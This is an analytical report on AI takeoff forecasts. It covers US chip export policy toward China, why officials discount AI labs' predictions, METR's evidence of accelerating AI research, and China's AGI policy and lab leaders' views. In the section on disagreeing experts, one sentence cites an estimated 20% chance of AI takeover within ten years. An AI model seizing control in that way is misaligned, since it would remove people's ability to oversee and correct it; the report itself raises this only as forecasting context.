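On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and forthcoming Rubin chips remained off limits (Boak 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The Commerce Department would vet the buyers. The US government would take 25%, up from the 15% proposed in August (ARY News, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*). The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Anthropic had wanted in March to keep from China.

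The decision to allow H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which in July had called denying advanced computing to adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". By December, officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China the best chips and selling it none. They believed a complete ban would help Huawei sell its own AI chips in China, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

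This reasoning depends on how soon a takeoff would come. Chinese labs could use the extra computing power within months of delivery. The United States would benefit more slowly, as Huawei lost customers and revenue over years. If AI were about to start speeding up its own development, the computing power available to Chinese labs in 2026 and 2027 would matter far more than Huawei's market share in 2030. The decision therefore suggests that Trump did not expect a takeoff that soon, or doubted that a lead in computing would decide it. It is better evidence of the administration's views than Vance's speech or Sacks's post, because the administration was giving up something it had said it valued.

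Other motives could have produced the same decision. Boak connects it to Trump's close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The fee would bring in money, and Trump was pleased that Xi Jinping had "responded positively". Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Trump made the decision after weeks of deliberation with advisers, so it need not reflect what all of them believed.

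Trump allowed H200 sales to China but held back Blackwell and Rubin, so he did not treat the chips as ordinary exports. He wrote that the policy would "keep America’s lead in AI", but a government can want to stay ahead without expecting a takeoff. The risk depended on how many H200s China could buy, and he did not give a number.

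## Why governments discount the labs' forecasts

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Nine months later, Trump let Nvidia sell China chips that would matter most if that forecast was right. Officials who act this way are discounting the forecast, giving it less weight because of who made it and why. Some discounting is sensible, since labs aren't neutral and are sometimes wrong. Officials in Beijing have many of the same reasons for it as officials in Washington.

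### What labs gain from bold forecasts

A company that seems close to AGI can attract more investment and present its requests for power plants, export controls or relief from state laws as nationally urgent. According to *The making of Anthropic*, the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR published its finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled.

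A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false, because a company that really was close to AGI would want the same money and the same rules. Labs also sometimes have reasons to understate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress" includes doubling the old pace, so the company may have preferred a figure slightly under two. Officials who assumed that labs always exaggerate would have revised the public claim downward, away from the private estimate.

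The same suspicion applies to Chinese start-ups that need investors, though less to DeepSeek, which had none to impress.

### How much an announcement is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

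Suppose a lab knows how much preparation for AI is justified, on a scale from 0 to 100. The government knows only that every level is equally likely, and wants to prepare exactly as much as is justified. The lab always wants ten points more. If officials believed exact numbers, the lab would add ten to each, so officials can't trust exact numbers. But the lab can still credibly report "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Officials who hear "low" prepare at 15, the middle of that range, and officials who hear "high" prepare at 65. A lab whose true number is exactly 30 wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which it reports. It prefers "low" if the true number is below 30 and "high" if it is above, so it has no reason to misreport. If the lab wanted 25 points more than was justified, the "low" range would disappear and officials would learn nothing from the report.

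According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender and receiver with identical interests can share everything, but talk is worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss. Labs and governments fall between these extremes. Both would suffer from a takeoff that nobody had prepared for, but they disagree about subsidies and rules. This model of communication suggests that officials should give some weight to a lab's general message that AI will soon be very powerful, and much less to the exact year it predicts.

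A hypothetical example shows roughly how much a government might discount a lab's forecast. The government thinks there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff within a few years. The lab would announce a takeoff 95% of the time if one was coming and 60% of the time if it was not. In 1,000 such cases, the lab announces a takeoff in 95 of the 100 where one is coming and in 540 of the 900 where it is not. The announcement is therefore right in 95 of 635 cases, which raises the government's estimate from 10% to only about 15%.

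A costly act by a lab would be much stronger evidence than a forecast. Suppose a lab would give up a large source of revenue to prepare for takeoff 50% of the time if takeoff was coming, but only 5% of the time if it wasn't. A government that saw the lab do this should raise its estimate of the chance of takeoff from 10% to about 53%. The labs' calls in 2026 to slow down might be evidence of this kind, depending on what the labs would give up.

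If five labs each decided independently to forecast a takeoff, their announcements would raise the estimated probability of one from 10% to about 53%. But the labs compete for the same investors and lobby the same officials, so their decisions aren't independent. If a rising market leads all five to make bold forecasts together, the other four announcements add nothing to the first, and the estimate should rise only to about 15%. A lab that declined to predict a takeoff would provide more information than one that predicted it, because on the same numbers its silence should lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.4%.

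A lab risks more by lying in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which speakers can lie without penalty, to verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. Anthropic's share filing falls between the two.

### Evidence that officials cannot see

Labs use their best models internally before they release them, so outsiders see progress late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation. An official who saw no acceleration before November 2026 may have had only the public models to look at.

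Anthropic's redactions limited the usefulness of METR's study. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material could speed up other AI developers. White acknowledged that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can keep secrets from its competitors and still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

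Byrne's reply is also the best answer to officials who say they can't judge evidence they can't see. Governments can demand evidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic's. Lack of access was a good excuse until METR published a table of the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss, which made it clear what to ask for.

Beijing can pressure its own labs, but the strongest evidence of acceleration is at an American company. The public part of that evidence reached Chinese readers quickly. A week after METR's report, the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网 published *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which gave the report's main estimate, the range under other assumptions and a warning that AI's share of the acceleration was a subjective guess. The article also mentioned the redactions.

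### Experts who disagree

The forecasts available to officials in late 2025 were several years apart. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gave a median date of the start of 2032 for the full automation of research engineering at the leading company. Redwood, an AI safety group, had no obvious wish to play AI down, since the same post put the chance of a literal AI takeover within ten years at about 20%. In China, Robin Li of Baidu and Liang of DeepSeek also disagreed openly.

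When forecasts differ, officials often choose the latest date, although the disagreement is a reason to prepare for several. Experts can also err by being too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### The forecasting record

Lab leaders have missed most of the forecasts that have come due. The best-known miss is Amodei's forecast on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts forecasts by Altman and Musk as misses. The Ledger is a small site that uses two AI models to check its verdicts, so its table is only a guide.

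| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, though coding agents spread soon after |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, but true of some engineers |
| Amodei: AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |
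| Anthropic: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: AGI within five years | About 2030 | Open |
| Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2035 | Open |

The record looks worse than it is, because the forecasts with the shortest deadlines come due first. Forecasts of AGI around 2030 can't have failed yet. How far the forecasts missed also matters. Seven months after Amodei's 90% forecast, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic added. When The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of code across the industry and gave the forecast an F. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was quoting engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer wrote any code. By May, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the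 company's code.

Amodei was right about the direction but months too early. Redwood Research thought his forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, roughly two to three times the four and a half months he had implied. If Anthropic's forecast to the White House were off by the same factor, powerful AI would arrive between late 2028 and mid-2030 instead of at the end of 2026. One miss is a poor basis for a general rule, but even an official who applied this correction strictly would have had to prepare for powerful AI around the end of Trump's term.

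Amodei's reaction to the missed prediction is a better reason for distrust than the miss itself. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood Research concluded that people should put little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks and more in precise claims in system cards, the technical documents that labs publish with new models. Anthropic's official documents also had weaknesses. When the company reported in 2026 that its staff felt four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey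 behind it was small and loosely worded.

Chinese officials have few missed dates to hold against their own labs. Liang's "two, five or ten years" doesn't run out until 2034, and most of the other founders had given no date before 2025.

### Budgets, elections and promotions

Some officials may believe a forecast and still have little reason to act on it. American agencies write their budget requests about a year before the money arrives, so the requests they wrote in the autumn of 2026 covered spending from October 2027. Politicians who prepare for a takeoff will have wasted money if it never comes, and a successor may get the credit if it comes after the next election. A new data centre or a lower electricity bill is easier to show voters than preparations for a takeoff.

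Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but the local officials who rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025 also wanted quick results to show, and they could show people a chatbot in a government office more easily than a plan for recursive self-improvement.

These pressures explain why governments don't act, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. An official who says "AGI is hype" because there is no budget for it is treating a lack of money as a reason to doubt the forecasts. The pressures also apply least to the preparations that need the fewest resources, such as reading the labs' internal evidence.

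### Slow diffusion

Many economists expect AI to change the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to reorganize around electric motors. Companies have to redesign jobs, retrain people and satisfy regulators before a better model makes them more productive. This reason for discounting the labs' forecasts fits Beijing best, because Chinese policy has measured AI's success by its spread through industry since 2017.

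This argument is strong when applied to the economy but weak when applied to takeoff, because AI could speed up its own development if a handful of labs adopted it, regardless of what farms and hospitals did. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers added each day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much as in 2024. The increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. But it does show how quickly a company that builds AI can reorganize itself around it.

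Sales have also grown quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But revenue from a few very large customers can grow this fast while most businesses barely change, so economists may still be right about productivity.

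### Outside evidence and the AI Futures Project

For most of this period, outsiders had little firm evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but linked them to reasoning models, and a new training method can raise scores faster without AI doing any of the research. METR tried to measure directly how much AI helped programmers by having them do some tasks without it. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026 so many developers were refusing to work without AI that the results were only very weak evidence. The developers who refused were probably the ones who gained the most from AI.

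The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, show how some informed outsiders changed their minds. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fast takeoff during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a lab would value more than all its human software engineers had moved to late 2029, before *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change.

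METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Using an index that combines many tests into one score, it found that the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble most real work.

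METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If that is right, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used this figure on 10 November. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down a lot. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Extending recent trends gave them dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

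The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error there would skew their results together. The forecasters also warned that they had written quickly and could not yet explain why their earlier model had been so wrong.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, but tripling both makes it three times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models does not explain the acceleration, but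 experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If it were exactly half, AI would still be making progress about 1.45 times as fast, more than Greenblatt had expected.

### When discounting became a mistake

Governments had good reason to discount the labs' forecasts heavily throughout 2025. The labs mostly stood to lose little if their forecasts were wrong, the most famous forecast had not come true by its stated date, and well-informed outsiders who took AI very seriously expected a takeoff years later than Anthropic did. Sacks fairly observed that August that no lab was pulling ahead of the others. But it was never reasonable to treat the chance of an early takeoff as zero, since even a 10% or 15% chance of an event this large deserves preparation.

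The first half of 2026 is harder to judge. Anthropic reported large gains but based them on poor surveys, and METR's experiment could neither confirm the gains nor rule them out. Other well-informed people were also waiting for better evidence, so an official who did the same was not unusual.

By the end of September this excuse had become weaker. Mowshowitz points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was the kind of precise, official claim that Redwood had said it would believe. He thinks anyone whom METR surprised in November had already made a mistake, because people inside the labs had been warning of this. That is a fairer criticism of those who ignored the system card, but it is too harsh on those who ignored speeches and interviews, because lab leaders had reasons to give the same warnings whether or not they were true.

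After 5 November, it was a mistake to dismiss the acceleration as marketing. METR does not sell AI, had seen the internal data and had not expected the result. Officials could still reasonably doubt that a takeoff would come in 2027, because METR had measured one company, over one year, mostly on well-defined tasks. But officials in Washington could no longer reasonably give the labs' forecast as little weight as in 2025, and neither could officials in Beijing, where anyone could read the main figures within a week.

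## China's AI Plus policy and its five-year plan

In August 2025 China's State Council told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and public services, under a policy called AI Plus. The five-year plan of March 2026 repeated much of that policy and added a clause about AGI. Analysts relying on largely the same documents disagree about whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI or is barely interested in it.

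### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's welfare, governance and international cooperation. They set adoption targets for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They give no figure for 2035, when China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

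The State Council did not explain how to measure these percentages. Its list of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so part of the increase might come from people routinely replacing old phones. The targets give almost no information about how capable officials expect AI to become, because China could reach 90% with models no better than those of 2025.

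A later part of the document concerns the resources that adoption needs:

- **Basic research.** Officials are to support AI theory, new model architectures and several technical routes at once, as well as more efficient ways to train and run models.
- **Computing.** They are to back "breakthrough innovation" in AI chips, speed up work on very large computing clusters and connect data centres in a national network.
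- **Open source.** Universities are encouraged to count contributions to open-source projects towards students' course credits and to recognize them as staff achievements.

All of this would help a country that wanted AGI, and all of it would help a country that wanted cheap, reliable chatbots.

The State Council also wants AI to speed up scientific discovery. It names biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks as fields for joint work with AI. It does not list AI research, which AI would have to speed up for recursive self-improvement to happen, though the phrase "and other fields" could include it. Officials are to use AI to assess risks to employment, and to steer innovation towards areas that create work. The State Council evidently expected some disruption to jobs, but of a kind that ordinary labour policy could handle.

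### Gong Ke on what the document omits

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy at Nankai University, discussed AI Plus at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he said the policy does not mention AGI or chips. He thought the government understood the importance of both but had chosen to put more emphasis on diffusion and adoption, and to move AI "from chat to product to services".

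Gong was right that the State Council's policy leaves out AGI, but wrong about chips, which its section on computing mentions. The mistake slightly weakens his argument. The policy supports the computing and basic research that a frontier lab needs, without specifying what they should lead to. If the State Council had left out chips as well as AGI, the policy would look like a deliberate turn away from frontier research.

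Gong's explanation still fits the targets, which measure only adoption. It also fits his preferences, since Qian reports that Gong thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more for China than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

### Where AGI appears in the five-year plan

China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole economy and influence budgets, regulation and officials' careers. The newest plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index.

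The plan mentions AGI in the fourth of its 18 parts, which is about digital technology. The mention is in chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data. There, a sentence in the section on algorithms encourages work on AI agents, robots and other techniques, and calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, the term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models and models for particular industries.

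The verbs in the plan's Chinese text range from firm to tentative, and the one attached to AGI is among the weakest.

| Aim | Commitment | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other key technologies | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs | Chapter 8 |
| "Brain-like general intelligence systems" | Build | Chapter 8, list of frontier research |
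| AI theory and core technology | Speed up breakthroughs | Chapter 12 |
| Very large computing clusters | Study whether to build | Chapter 12 |
| AGI (通用人工智能) | Explore paths | Chapter 12 |
| AI Plus | Implement fully | Chapter 13 |

EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has "actively exploring", but the Chinese sentence has no word for "actively". The entry on brain-like systems uses a firmer verb and suggests more ambition than the AGI clause. It is part of an item on brain science, after research on treating brain diseases, and has no date or budget.

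AGI is also absent from the plan's list of "future industries", which includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. The industry ministry had put 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") on a similar list in 2023. Perhaps officials dropped it because large models had become an existing industry, which would mean that the ministry had chatbots in mind when it used the term in 2023.

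None of the plan's 20 main indicators is a target for AI. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from core digital industries, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% to 12.5%. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the premier's annual work report, issued the same month, did not mention AGI. She infers that AGI is important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan.

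The clause still matters. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it is the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly used the term in 2023. A laboratory seeking money for AGI research can now cite the five-year plan in its application. But the clause provides no funding and does not require officials to deliver anything by 2030.

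### The economy that planners expect in 2030

The plan's economic goals are better evidence of what officials expect from takeoff than the AGI clause is. Officials want GDP per person to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7% a year. They also want urban unemployment to stay below 5.5%, close to its 2025 level, and household incomes to grow in step with GDP.

Zheng Shanjie, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. That is about 7% of China's GDP in 2025. The State Council had set the same figure in its 2017 plan, five years before ChatGPT. If officials expected machines to be able to do most human work by 2030, they would probably have raised it.

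Governments also publish such goals to reassure people, so they are unlikely to include mass unemployment in them. According to AI Safety in China, the plan does provide for monitoring AI's effect on jobs, retraining workers and helping them find employment. It also extends the system of risk warnings and emergency response that Xi had called for in April 2025, but the only AI dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, fewer than a government preparing for a takeoff would be likely to include.

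Local governments have adopted the policy's numerical targets. In July 2026, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the 90% adoption target and added a target of its own for a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030.

### The argument that AGI is a state goal

Before the five-year plan came out, the Jamestown Foundation argued that Beijing pursues frontier research and AI adoption as parts of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and research could give China control of AGI. On this view, Beijing's enthusiasm for AI in factories is not evidence that it lacks interest in AGI.

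Its best evidence is institutional and shows clearly that parts of the Chinese state have been supporting AGI research for years. In 2020 two national ministries and the Beijing city government backed a new institute, headed by Zhu Song-Chun, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals for work on general AI in fields such as robotics and brain-inspired systems.

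The argument is much weaker for national strategy than for these projects. The Jamestown Foundation dates AGI's entry into industrial policy to a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, but the passage it quotes from the official summary refers to "general large models" (通用大模型), which the five-year plan lists separately from AGI. The foundation also describes AI Plus as a set of "AGI-linked targets", although the State Council never used the term AGI and set targets only for adoption.

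The five-year plan mentions AGI, which supports the Jamestown Foundation's view that AGI was becoming an explicit goal. But the foundation also expected more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, and the plan's main indicators include neither. Such targets could still appear in later plans for particular sectors.

The CSET paper *Wuhan's AI Development* gives a different reason to take adoption seriously as a path to AGI, arguing that exposing AI to real-world problems in the city supports China's progress towards general AI. If so, a warehouse robot that moves boxes also generates experience from which a more general system can learn. The theory is plausible, and many Chinese researchers share it. But Wuhan is one city, and its projects are weak evidence of what the national leadership intends.

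Qian suggests another explanation for these projects, which is that state-backed labs interpret AI Plus "creatively" to justify the AGI research they already wanted to do. The same project could then appear in both a report on AGI and an official's adoption statistics, even if the official and the researchers had different goals.

The Jamestown Foundation counts both adoption and research as signs of the strategy, so more adoption can't refute its argument. That argument would be weaker if the ministries let their AGI institutes shrink while spending on adoption grew. CSET's argument would be weaker if data from factories and public services never reached the people building general systems.

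### The argument that Beijing wants adoption

Most outside analysts have reached the opposite conclusion. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, bases this conclusion largely on the Politburo's April 2025 study session, where Xi called for an orientation towards applications. The Jamestown Foundation cites Xi's instruction at the same session to seize the initiative and "win the advantage" in AI. Xi said both, so the session does little to settle the dispute. Rinehart also cites the 2024 meeting of China's parliament, where most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, though some had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before.

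Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers consider current methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also saw no sign of a huge state project to build AGI.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* also debated intentions. In early 2025, it judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. For example, the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, but spread it across chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk would change its view if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and spoke differently in public. The five-year plan changed the public language a little, but it does not concentrate resources to that degree.

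Kyle Chan, who writes a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, made the most detailed case for adoption in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), a month before the plan came out. He compares AI Plus with "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy to spread the internet through industry and public services. Chan observes that nobody "won" the internet, and that the question for Beijing was who could make the most of it over time. A government that thinks of AI this way can invest heavily for decades without worrying much about who reaches AGI first.

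Chan argues that 通用人工智能 means general-purpose AI in national documents, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chan cites the *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo meeting of 2023. The quoted passage calls the technology "strong AI" and describes it as generalizing in a human-like way and solving new problems creatively, which is close to a definition of AGI. Only the article's examples, such as combining text, images and speech, support Chan's reading.

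### Three signs of a race

Chan also considers whether Beijing might be racing in secret. Chinese officials use the term AGI openly, and if they wanted to hide an interest in it, they would probably stop company founders from talking about it so often. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a government could talk openly about AGI and still run a secret project. Chan therefore puts more weight on three kinds of action that would be hard to reconcile with a focus on adoption.

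In early 2026 Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government sprinting towards AGI would have let in as many as it could get. Trump's decision to sell the H200 to China was similar, since each government put the long-term position of its chip industry ahead of computing power in the near term. Beijing's limits suggest that it, too, did not expect the next year or two to be decisive.

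**Central control of computing.** In the scenario Chan describes, Beijing would take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and combine them. The five-year plan's national computing network would instead send work to data centres with spare capacity, so that China gets more from the chips it has, as Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum. Officials also want companies to build and run computing facilities on market terms. The proposed study of very large clusters matters because a decision to build one would be the first real step towards the centralisation Chan describes.

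**Closed models.** Beijing would stop labs from giving away their best models. Both AI Plus and the five-year plan support open source, but the evidence on this sign is now mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that lab leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, but public reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones.

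These tests would detect a government that expected AGI within a few years and thought the first to build it would win. They would probably miss one that was funding research but expected AGI around 2040, because it would have no reason to hurry. Each action could also have other causes. For example, Beijing might restrict model exports to protect Chinese companies from imitators or to respond to American controls.

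### "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled"

Qian thinks China's leaders are curious about AGI but not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will surpass people at nearly everything within years and that this justifies enormous investment. In Qian's description, scientists who believe in AGI are gradually gaining influence over policy, but the leaders mostly want AI to solve nearer problems, such as a shrinking workforce.

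This position fits the evidence better than either of the stronger ones. It explains the ministries' support for an AGI institute and the clause in the five-year plan, but also the clause's weak verb and the lack of any target.

The evidence that scientists influenced the plan's wording is weaker. Qian notes that the phrase about developing general and industry-specific models together matches an idea that Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024 as a path to AGI. But the industry ministry had used nearly the same phrase in June 2025 when discussing how to modernize manufacturing, so the drafters may have copied it from the ministry without thinking of AGI. AI Safety in China found that many of the plan's other phrases repeat AI Plus almost word for word.

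Costigan reads the AGI clause more modestly than Qian does, as a reference to "general-purpose" AI. If she is right, even "curious" overstates what the plan shows, though the ministries' support for Zhu's institute would still be evidence of curiosity.

If the Chinese government set a budget and a deadline for AGI, that would show it was more than curious. If ministries left the term out of their detailed plans for carrying out the five-year plan, that would suggest the clause had meant little. Even then, the evidence would be uncertain, since Qian warns against judging Chinese ambitions by official wording.

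## What Chinese lab leaders have expected since 2025

China's five-year plan treats AGI as something to explore, but the leaders of the country's labs have been much bolder. Beijing has focused on deployment, but The Wire China calls it a misconception to infer that the labs weren't working at the frontier. Since September 2025, several lab leaders have described AI that surpasses people or builds its own successors, subjects most of the founders had not discussed before. They disagree about how this will happen, and very few give dates.

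### Alibaba and Z.ai in September 2025

In a speech in September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) said that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. He gave no date, which makes his prediction hard to refute, and the prediction suited Alibaba's business. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found the "grandiose goal" notable but added that "in reality, they’re selling cloud services".

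Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (then Zhipu AI), was more cautious a few days later. He told reporters that superintelligence, which Altman had just predicted by the end of the decade, was too vague a concept to attach to a particular year, according to Reuters. He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while "still falling far short in many areas". Such a system would not be superintelligent in the usual sense, and might not even be AGI. Zhang's caution is fairly credible because Z.ai was preparing to sell shares, which gave him a reason to promise more.

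Zhang is more confident about AGI itself. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he said AGI was probably achievable under a reasonable definition, and mentioned one that requires only average human ability across a range of skills. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a much higher threshold, the 90th percentile.

Zhang also expects room for several companies while the technology is changing quickly, because many research paths are still open. He thinks one company could dominate only once innovation slows. American labs often argue instead that rapid progress puts the leader out of reach. Zhang's view makes sense if progress comes from many separate ideas that rivals can copy or replace, but less so if one lab's AI starts producing most of the ideas.

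### The AGI-Next meeting

Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a meeting called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Researchers from Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent spoke there, but DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of what those researchers said.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, came closest to the American account of self-improvement. He said Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, and suggested that this might be a form of self-learning. But he saw this as "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap", because each example was still confined to a narrow setting. He thought the biggest obstacle was imagination, since people had not agreed on what a self-learning system would have to do to convince them.

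Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought AI was improving linearly and the progress only felt exponential. A small gain in coding ability can create a lot of economic value, so users notice a leap even when engineers see only a bit more work. This may well have been true of Qwen, but it fits Anthropic less well, since METR later found that Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

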